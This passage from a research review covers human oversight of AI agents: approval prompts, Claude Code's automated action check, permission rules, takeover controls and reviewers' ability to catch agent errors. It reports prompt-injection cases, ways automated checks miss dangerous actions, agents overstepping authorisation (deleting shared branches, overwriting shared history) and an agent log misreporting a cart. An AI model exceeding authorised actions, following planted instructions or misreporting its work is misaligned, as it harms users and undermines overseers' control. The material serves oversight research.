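Working closely with an agent can change a person's own ideas as well as what the agent does. Designers using Cleo discovered preferences they had not considered as they watched the design take shape. In 11 of the 255 requests, something the agent had made gave them an idea that they then worked into the design. One Cocoa user got search terms from the agent that were not what they had wanted, but kept most of them because the terms opened up another way of thinking about the problem.

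This influence is often useful, and it is one reason people like to work with others, but it creates a problem for oversight. A driver with haptic guidance can feel it pulling, but someone who reads a suggestion may not know afterwards whether an opinion was their own or came from the agent. If the agent has shaped the person's idea of a good result, the person is a less independent judge of that result. The Magentic-UI user who decided that five recipes were enough had adjusted the goal to match what the agent delivered.

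Cocoa's designers interviewed nine doctoral students before building the system and found some awareness of this risk. The students preferred to do the higher-level reasoning themselves. One said that ideas come from reading and tinkering, and another worried about no longer feeling enough ownership of the work. Son and colleagues warn that people who create things with AI may fixate on its first suggestions and end up with similar ideas. They also ask whether people have fewer occasions to compare alternatives or explain their choices when they can immediately replace the agent's output.

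None of these observations shows how strong the influence is. The designers might have arrived at the same preferences without the agent, and nobody asked them to design the same page alone. To measure the influence, researchers would have to assign people at random to work with or without an agent's suggestions and compare what they produce and believe. They could also vary what the agent suggests, to see whether people's views shift toward its suggestions.

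The same kind of experiment could compare sharing with trading. *Collaborative Gym* (2024) describes a similar study. People worked first with an agent that took turns and then with one that did not, and rated the result and their satisfaction after each session. Everyone followed that order, so practice could have affected the second session. *Pairit* (2026), a platform for live experiments on people working with AI, lets researchers decide whether the participant, the agent or both can edit a document. Researchers could randomly assign participants to these three arrangements, plant the same errors in each, and test whether people who write alongside an agent catch more of its mistakes or become more likely to agree with them.

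## Experiments on approval prompts and permission rules

Approval gates take less attention than working alongside an agent, and many people would rather spend that attention elsewhere. Experiments published in 2026 tested how well people decide at these gates, and whether rules written in advance or a second model can decide better.

### How a gate works in a coding agent

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has all the main kinds of gate. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it originally asked by default before every file edit and shell command. The harness displays the command and runs it only if the user approves. The user can also tell Claude Code to stop asking about commands of that kind.

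Users can make some of these decisions in advance. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and proposes a plan for approval before it changes anything. Users can also write rules that allow an action, block it or always call for a prompt, as Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* explains. Blocking rules hold in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. An allow rule can cover more than the user intended. Someone who is tired of approving Python scripts might allow every command that runs Python, but a Python script can delete or upload files, so the rule removes most of the protection.

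### How the automated action check works

In auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes the process:

1. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file or searching text, run at once. So do actions that a narrow allow rule covers. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run any code it likes.
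2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the user can review them later through version control.
3. The check reviews everything else, including shell commands and web requests. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to lean towards blocking.
4. If the quick decision is to block, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
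5. If the answer is still to block, the harness tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to the user. If the agent is running without a user interface, the session ends.

The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its calls. An agent therefore can't get a deletion approved by arguing for it, and instructions hidden in a web page never reach the check. But the check also lacks context, so if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

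The check tests whether the user authorised the action, which is stricter than testing whether the action serves the user's goal. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The check would block this because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

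Abbink doubted that a car could warn its driver in time that it had reached its limits. Auto mode avoids part of this problem by leaving the judgment to a separate model. But the user gets control back only after that model has repeatedly blocked actions. If it wrongly approves an action, no prompt appears, and the failure is as silent as the sensor fault in Flemisch's driving experiment.

### The experiment with 1,053 testers

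Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares auto mode's automated check with human reviewers. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed. Anthropic also put the same commands through the automated check.

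The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the check blocked 937 (89%). The check blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that the check let through. By subtraction, both stopped 137 commands and neither stopped 110.

Testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as they answered more prompts, falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate did not change. Based on these results, the next table shows how many of 1,000 dangerous commands would get through.

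| Who reviews the command | Share stopped | Dangerous commands let through per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Tester early in a session | About 17% | About 830 |
| Average tester | 13.6% | 864 |
| Tester after 50 or more prompts | About 5% | About 950 |
| Automated check | 89.0% | 110 |
| Check and average tester, if both must approve | 89.6% | 104 |

The last row shows that the testers would have added little to the check. They refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the commands that got past the check were also harder for people to spot. Asking a person to answer every prompt as well would have stopped six more commands out of 1,053.

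### Doubts about the experiment

A gap of 75 percentage points between people and software is far too large to be chance, but it might not be as large in real work. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people with nothing to lose from a deleted database may approve more than they would at work. The simulator studies of driving had the same weakness. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

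In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of action without close review.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, which is realistic because dangerous commands are rare in practice. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used. If it reused a few, the 89% depends mostly on whether the check recognised those few, and the experiment is much weaker evidence about the check than about people. Anthropic also does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been those who clicked quickly from the start, and fatigue would explain only part of the fall from 17% to 5%.

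The experiment also counted only the dangerous commands that each side stopped, so a useless check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The data on false alarms come from the engineering post, in which Anthropic reports how an earlier version of the check did on three sets of actions.

| Test | Quick decision alone | Full check |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions from Anthropic employees' sessions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
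| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second look removes nearly all the false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would have to take about 5,000 harmless actions before false alarms alone reached the limit of 20 blocks, so the check would seldom interrupt anyone needlessly. The 17% is less certain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9% and 30%.

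The low false-alarm rate and the 89% come from different versions of the check. Anthropic strengthened the check between March and August, and a check that blocks more dangerous commands may also block more harmless ones. The August post doesn't give a new false-alarm rate.

Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it gains if customers let Claude Code run for longer. It used outside testers for other tests. Apollo Research inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the results to improve the check. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. In this set, the improved check caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version caught. Over both sets, the share of missed attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although this average includes the attacks that Anthropic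 had used to improve the check.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that auto mode's check helps, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against those models when no check was running. The results for OpenAI's agent, Codex, are better evidence of what a check can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with Codex's automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of that review.

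In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) stress-tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous requests and found that it missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

### What the prompt shows

The testers may have done badly partly because permission prompts contain so little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out that prompts display commands and leave users to guess the effects. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it means approving all the code in the script.

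An approval prompt can show a clear command without revealing the problem. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the prompt shows that sending the report would violate the user's instruction.

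Hossain and colleagues tested four versions of the prompt on 80 volunteers, 20 per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful requests.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the tool call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
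| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence of the action | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The new design in the last row states the consequence in one sentence, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice data. It reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may be no better than the log. It gave no advantage over the log when the harm depended on a chain of steps. The researchers did not preregister their analysis.

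Even with the shortest prompt, these volunteers refused 45% of the harmful requests, compared with 13.6% for Anthropic's testers. The tasks differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But people soon learn to look for harmful requests when half the requests are harmful, just as drivers brake earlier when their automation often fails. People who have approved hundreds of harmless commands learn to expect the next one to be harmless too.

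Better prompts also take longer to read. At the median times in the table, 100 decisions would take about 27 minutes with the short description and 55 minutes with the consequence view. Most people won't spend that long on routine commands every day, so informative prompts work only if there are few of them.

### Rules that users write themselves

If people get tired of answering prompts, they could decide once, in advance, what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this in a preregistered experiment with 113 U.S. residents who did not work in software. Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through the same scripted day of 18 actions, from sorting an inbox to planning a trip. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading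 private messages.

Participants used one of three designs:

- **Approval at run time** (34 people): the assistant asked about every action.
- **Automatic review** (44 people): a model let eight of the required actions run and sent the other ten actions, including all seven cases of overreach, to the participant.
- **Own rules** (35 people): each participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

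| | Approval at run time | Automatic review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than people with automatic review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. A high share of required actions went ahead in all three groups. Rules cut the number of prompts, but it is uncertain whether they saved time compared with approving every action. The estimated saving was 12.9 seconds,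 with an interval from 46.3 seconds saved to 20.6 seconds lost.

The rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The "ask" rules sent 199 cases of overreach back to the participants, who approved 133 of them. The "allow" rules let through only 15 cases, and the "never" rules blocked 31 without needing anyone's attention. For private information, "never" would have stopped all the overreach without blocking anything the tasks required, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask". They couldn't have known this because they wrote the rules before the day began.

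Overreach in this experiment means going beyond the task, which is not always harmful. In the run-time group, 88% of people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm their flight, and they may have been glad of the help. Without that call, the approval rates are 32%, 40% and 61%, so the pattern remains. We don't know why people with rules approved so much more. The assistant never asked participants who had chosen "never", so the people it did ask may have been more permissive to begin with.

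Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among the 94 people from the original random assignment, the differences were slightly larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points, but only 16 of them had written rules. The study has a single author, and participants spent about 11 minutes on it, with no real money or data at stake. The study would be worth repeating with people's own accounts over several weeks.

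The automatic review in this experiment flagged every case of overreach and passed it to a person, who approved it 46% of the time. Claude Code's check blocks the action first and calls in the user only if the agent gets stuck. Blocking first gives tired or hurried people fewer chances to undo a correct decision, but the user sometimes has to insist on an action they want.

Participants in all three groups felt similarly in control, even though those with their own rules had the weakest protection. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor measure of how well a gate protects them.

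### Which actions need a person

Together, the experiments support using fewer prompts, but that alone is not enough. Even early in a session, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The remaining prompts also have to stand out from routine ones and show what the action will do.

It makes sense to keep approval prompts for the most damaging actions, even when the automated check finds that the user has given permission, because the user knows best what they meant. In most of the check's misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user had asked the agent to tidy up a pull request, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

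Governments and companies have reached similar conclusions. Singapore's governance framework for AI agents recommends that organisations require human approval at important points, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour or user-defined limits. OpenAI's Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. Supporters of this approach also want to relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is reasonable for common actions, but thousands of successful file edits are weak evidence of how an agent will behave the first time it can delete a customer database.

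One way to divide up the work would be as follows.

| Action | Suitable gate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or editing project files under version control | None | The user can review and undo the changes |
| Running ordinary commands or fetching web pages | Automated check | There are too many for a person to read |
| Paying, publishing, deleting shared data or changing a live system | Automated check, then a person who sees the exact effect | Mistakes are hard to undo, and waiting usually costs little |
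| Sending passwords or confidential data to outsiders | A rule that blocks the action | The agent rarely has a good reason to do it |

The third row works only if it stays short. If a company's agents publish something every few minutes, staff will soon approve publications as automatically as they approve commands. A delay may then work better than a prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown for reversible actions.

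Simon Willison, a software developer, thinks Claude Code's auto mode is better than constant approval requests. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) points out that the automated check would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He describes a software package that tells the agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but it installs a second package that steals data. Willison doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this.

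An 11% failure rate matters even more if an agent tries again after each block. If every attempt had an independent 11% chance of getting through, at least one of the first three would succeed about 30% of the time, before three blocks in a row could bring in the user. The true figure should be lower, because a check that blocks a command once will probably block a similar one. But an attacker who can vary the wording might succeed more often than the average suggests.

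Willison would rather run agents without access to the data or tools that could do harm, which protects the user even if the person, the rules and the check all fail. But Anthropic notes that this kind of isolation requires someone to configure each new capability, and that tasks needing the network break it. Limiting access is therefore the better protection when the agent's task is narrow, but a developer who wants an agent to work across a whole company's systems will still need gates.

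### The change of default

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans from 14 August 2026. Users who had already set a different default kept it. The mode remained optional at first for large companies and for customers who use Claude through cloud providers. According to Anthropic's documentation, current versions start interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code in auto mode on every plan.

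Auto mode's check should never approve sending code or passwords to outsiders, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. No mode automatically approves an action that the user has marked with an "ask" rule. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

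On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The published tests cover only Claude Code. In a coding project, users can usually undo the file edits that skip the check with version control, but they can't undo a sent email that way.

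## Experiments on watching, taking over and reviewing an agent's work

Between approval gates, an agent works alone, and the person can either watch and step in or wait and review the result. Stepping in prevents harm only if the person notices the problem, still has time to act, and has a working stop button. If the agent has already done damage, the person must also be able to undo it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification built from incidents, treats these as separate points where oversight can fail.

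### What a stop button does

An agent alternates between writing a tool call and waiting while the harness runs it, so the effect of the stop button depends on when the person presses it.

| When the person stops the agent | What the software can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| The model is still writing the next call | Discard the unfinished call | Nothing from this step |
| The harness is running the call | Abort the call or let it finish | A partial or complete change |
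| The call has finished | Prevent the next call | The whole change, unless somebody undoes it |

The middle row is the difficult case. If a command is moving 1,000 files, aborting it may leave 400 in the new folder and 600 in the old one. If it finishes, all of them will have moved, but the person will at least know where they are.

*Task-State Governance* (2026) describes TaskVM, a research prototype for agents that click through websites and apps. When the user pauses the agent, TaskVM freezes it at the boundary of the current step. The user can then correct a detail or change the goal, and the agent keeps any finished work that is still valid. Each run has a version number that increases with every such change, so the software can distinguish old instructions from new ones.

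A model can keep working from old instructions because it often runs on a remote server. In an example from *Serving a Revisable World* (2026), a coding agent is about to change how other programs connect to a piece of software when the user tells it to change only the internal code. The server has to stop working on the old plan and hold back any text it has produced for that plan. But it should keep its processed copy of the code, which the new plan also needs.

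An agent that uses a screen can also act on an outdated picture. In a colour-matching game in *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), the agent chose the cyan square but took 5.8 seconds to click, and by then the squares had moved. An automated watcher detected the change and discarded the click. A person would have had to spot the change, work out which square the agent was aiming for and stop it within a few seconds. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, point out that a simple click can be high-risk if it confirms a destructive action.

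### Handing control back and undoing the damage

After a person steps in, the agent has to take account of what changed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) gives an example in which an agent is comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user adds that the trip starts from Randyland. In the failed run, the agent may acknowledge the message, but it leaves the old starting point in the map's search form and reports times for the wrong trip. A user who saw only the acknowledgement would think the correction had worked.

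TaskVM's rollback can counteract some actions by taking further ones, such as sending a cancellation after a booking, but this does not guarantee that everything returns to its earlier state. For a completed payment, TaskVM shows the user that the step is irreversible instead of offering a misleading undo button.

These are designs, and there is much less evidence that agents recover well in practice. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* concludes that the evidence for agents' growing ability to act is stronger than the evidence for their ability to recover from mistakes. It also warns against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

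### Takeover and watch modes in products

OpenAI's Operator, which became part of ChatGPT agent in 2025, let users take over the browser and required them to watch it work on sensitive sites. According to Feng and colleagues, both products stopped taking their regular screenshots in this watch mode. That protects the user's privacy but may leave less of a record for anyone reviewing the run later.

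Feng and colleagues doubt that requiring people to watch ensures they pay attention. They compare watch mode to Tesla's Full Self-Driving, where drivers have to keep their hands on the wheel but may still be inattentive. Software can check that a browser tab is open or a hand is on the wheel, but neither check shows whether the person is thinking about the task.

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) studied when people take over from an agent. They recorded 20 people who each completed 20 web tasks with a browser agent they could pause or override. On the ten tasks the researchers set, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the person 1.6. On the ten tasks participants chose, the agent averaged 6.1 steps and the person 0.9.

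People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent out of a loop, or to handle things it struggled with, such as captchas. They also stepped in when they realised they had left something out. For example, they specified the brand of toothpaste they wanted only after seeing the agent head for a different one.

Guo and colleagues sorted the 20 participants into four groups. One group rarely intervened, another stepped in late and finished the task themselves, a third often alternated with the agent, and the last made brief corrections and then handed control back. With so few participants the grouping can only be rough, but it shows that a single takeover design will not suit everyone.

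The researchers also trained models to predict when a user would step in. Users rated agents with this ability 36.8% more useful. But the models learn from when people actually intervene, which may not be when they should. If a user overlooks an error, the training data marks that moment as one where the agent could safely continue. Such a model could make an agent less annoying but also lead it to continue past the kinds of errors its users overlook.

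### Supervising an agent on deceptive websites

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested whether supervision protects people from dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate users into choices they might not otherwise make. They built 16 websites with one dark pattern each, such as a pre-ticked box that agrees to data sharing. Twenty-two people each did eight tasks alone and supervised the agent Operator on the other eight.

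The table shows how often people avoided the dark pattern. It lists separately the five patterns on which Operator had stopped to ask for confirmation in an earlier test without a supervisor. Operator avoided the other 11 by itself in that test.

| Dark pattern | Person alone | Person supervising Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-selected setting | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
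| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Registration that only looks compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| Important information in disguise | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Average of the other 11 patterns | 89.9% | 98.4% |

Tang and colleagues say that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show an improvement in ten, a tie at 100% in four and a decline in two. The declines and some of the improvements are small, and each percentage comes from only 10 to 12 people. Average avoidance across all 16 patterns rose from 72% to 85%.

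Some of this gain probably came from Operator rather than from supervision. On the 11 patterns that Operator had avoided alone, the supervisor mostly just had to let it continue. On the other five, where an agent most needs a person's judgment, people supervising Operator still fell for the dark pattern 46% of the time on average.

Supervision also had drawbacks. Participants said they had not noticed a dark pattern in 66% of cases when supervising and 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the product or browser tab the agent had chosen, which Tang and colleagues call attentional tunnelling. One accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then went back to the website and realised they might be too small.

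Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the live browser, and often missed actions because the screen changed so quickly. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had made a choice. Participants were frustrated when it picked one of several reasonable options without asking them. They were happy to delegate form-filling and searching, but wanted to make financial decisions themselves.

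The experiment is a better test of vetoing an agent than of taking over from it. Participants watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, skip or allow to continue. Many avoided a dark pattern by skipping the task when something looked odd, for example when Operator did not scroll through the terms and conditions. Participants could skip a task without having to finish it themselves, whereas a real user who stops the agent still has to do the task, such as buying bin bags.

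### Finding errors in a browser agent's work

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) count the mistakes in what appear to be the same Magentic-UI sessions described earlier, in which 12 people ran three tasks at once. Participants could watch the browser live and take it over, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe searches and ten of twelve aquarium price comparisons. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical errors.

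In the aquarium task, the agent estimated the child's ticket price in six sessions because it couldn't find the real one. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although Washington residents can get a different price. Only two participants noticed this, one because Magentic-UI asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

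The one failed pizza order shows that a person who steps in can lose track too. The participant added garlic puffs and fries, then believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the cart when there were only two.

To make errors easier to find, the researchers then tested three types of summary of finished runs on 12 people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study. A flowchart of the agent's steps was least effective. Participants using it spotted 39% of the wrong answers, and several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, participants spotted 65%, though each summary covered different tasks.

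For the final study, the researchers built a display around this list and linked each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants judged four finished runs with the new display and four with a copy of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
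| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain in accuracy comes entirely from two correct answers they rejected with the original display. The new display made people faster and more confident but no better at catching mistakes. Its green ticks may be partly responsible, because they marked a requirement as met whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong.

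### Silent defects in code

Programmers can test an agent's work, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks, defective code that failed the supplied checks in two, and defective code that passed them in the other two, which the researchers call a silent defect. They had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

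The study distinguishes three ways of measuring oversight:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they checked the work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
- **Effective oversight** is whether they find and fix the defect.

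Participants did plenty of checking but often missed the defect. The table follows the 71 silent-defect tasks with usable results through each stage.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The person checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| A check concerned a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| A check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| The person recognised the defect | 30 |
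| The person fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in another way, for a total of 28 (39%). In 34 of the 43 failures, they never produced evidence that would have exposed the defect. They reran the example they had been given, asked the agent to check its own code, or tested for a different problem.

One task was to calculate what a member owed from a list of charges, refunds and cancellations, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Testing a cancelled charge would have been sensible but would not have revealed the mistake. To find it, the person had to enter a charge and an equal refund, and notice that the balance was not zero.

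Participants' confidence hardly differed between success and failure. In the first round, it averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they did not. Participants rated their confidence 4 or 5 in 79% of the failures, so a company could not rely on reviewers' confidence to decide which work needs a second look. Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's other ratings.

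Measures of activity can also be misleading. Participants spent a larger share of their time not typing on tasks where they fixed the defect (62%) than on tasks where they did not (43%), perhaps because they were reading and thinking. Measurements of eye movements, heart activity and breathing did not reliably predict whether someone would miss a defect.

Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If delegating work erodes skills, as Mitchell and colleagues argue, it may also erode the ability to review that work.

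Participants fixed between 8% and 75% of the defects depending on the task, so the overall success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. The tasks were short, and two-thirds of them contained a defect, which would make most people suspicious. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. One participant said the results had made them suspect a trap. Reviewers who rarely get such feedback might do worse.

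A visible failure may also make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed checks, compared with one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, the known errors that Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting to keep reviewers alert would have to come often to work.

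### Reacting in time and knowing that something is wrong

Driving researchers mostly study how quickly a person can take over. In the Michigan experiments, one second was often too little for drivers using autopilot, but four seconds were usually enough because drivers knew what was wrong and what to do once the obstacle came into view.

The programmers were under no such time pressure. They recognised the silent defect in 32 of 71 tasks (45%), counting the two they fixed by another route, and fixed 28 of those 32 (88%). Recognising the problem was much harder than correcting it. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed a defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but part of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

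Under Petermeijer's rule, a long time budget favours traded control. The extra time helps less when someone is overseeing an agent, because they may look at the work for several minutes and see nothing wrong. A driver hears a chime when it is time to take over, but an agent that hasn't detected its own mistake gives no such signal.

Some agent failures combine both difficulties. A person may notice a wrong recipient just as the agent sends an email, too late to stop it. Staging the email would give them time, but they would still have to know what to check. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that interfaces should show which requirements the tests have not covered, so that a reviewer of the billing code would see that nobody had tried a refund. They did not test this idea, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' results suggest caution, because a clearer list of requirements made people more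 confident without helping them catch more errors.

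## Usage data, interviews and surveys on how people oversee agents

In the experiments, researchers decided when people saw an agent's work and what they could do about it. People who use agents for their own work decide this themselves, and their choices often vary from task to task. Company logs record their clicks, while interviews and surveys collect their own accounts of what they do.

### Approving less and interrupting more

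Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's models, including Claude Code sessions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn begins when the agent starts working and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

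Anthropic thinks people keep overseeing agents as they gain experience but change how they do it. In its view, new users check each action beforehand and rarely need to stop the agent midway, while experienced users let it run and step in when something goes wrong.

However, some of the extra interruptions probably replace refusals. A user who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a prompt, but a user who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. According to Anthropic's August 2026 post, users refuse 3% of permission prompts. If a turn contains three prompts and each refusal is independent, a user refuses at least one in 1 − 0.97³ ≈ 9% of turns. Three prompts per turn is only an assumption, but new users could be stopping the agent as often as experienced users, or more often.

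Turns may also get longer as people gain experience. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each message from a novice set off about five actions and each from an expert about 12. The study rated how well people knew the subject of their task, not how long they had used Claude Code. But if long-time users' turns grow in the same way, their interruptions would fall from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions.

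The curves also compare different people at different session counts. They cover only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the post appeared in February averaged about five a day. People who tried Claude Code and gave up, or who use it once a week, appear only at the start of the curves. Both curves are averages, so they don't show whether the people who turn approvals off are the ones who interrupt.

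*SWE-chat* (2026), a public dataset of real coding sessions from outside Anthropic, reports that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users. They pushed back on the agent's output in 45.7% of turns, often to correct it or report a failure. Pushing back is a broader category than interrupting, but the tenfold difference suggests that most correction happens after the agent has stopped.

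### When the agent stops to ask

Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The table lists the most common reasons for both kinds of stop. Claude classified these reasons using samples of 500,000 turns and 500,000 interruptions.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
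|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to do the next step | 7% |
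| To get approval before acting | 11% | The user changed the requirements | 5% |

Only about a third of interruptions supplied context or a correction. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they interrupt to inform or correct the agent in about 3% of turns.

The number of questions an agent asks does not show whether it asked at the right moments. Anthropic concedes that Claude may stop at the wrong time or ask unnecessary questions. To check the timing, someone would have to collect cases in which the agent should have asked and count how often it did.

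Among other customers, who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people seem to be less involved in harder tasks. Anthropic estimates that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Claude made these judgments too. Manual checks showed that it sometimes counted a person as involved when no one was, so both figures are upper limits.

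### Standing permissions

Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and it suspects that many users click without reading. The approval rate alone cannot confirm this, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which commands were dangerous.

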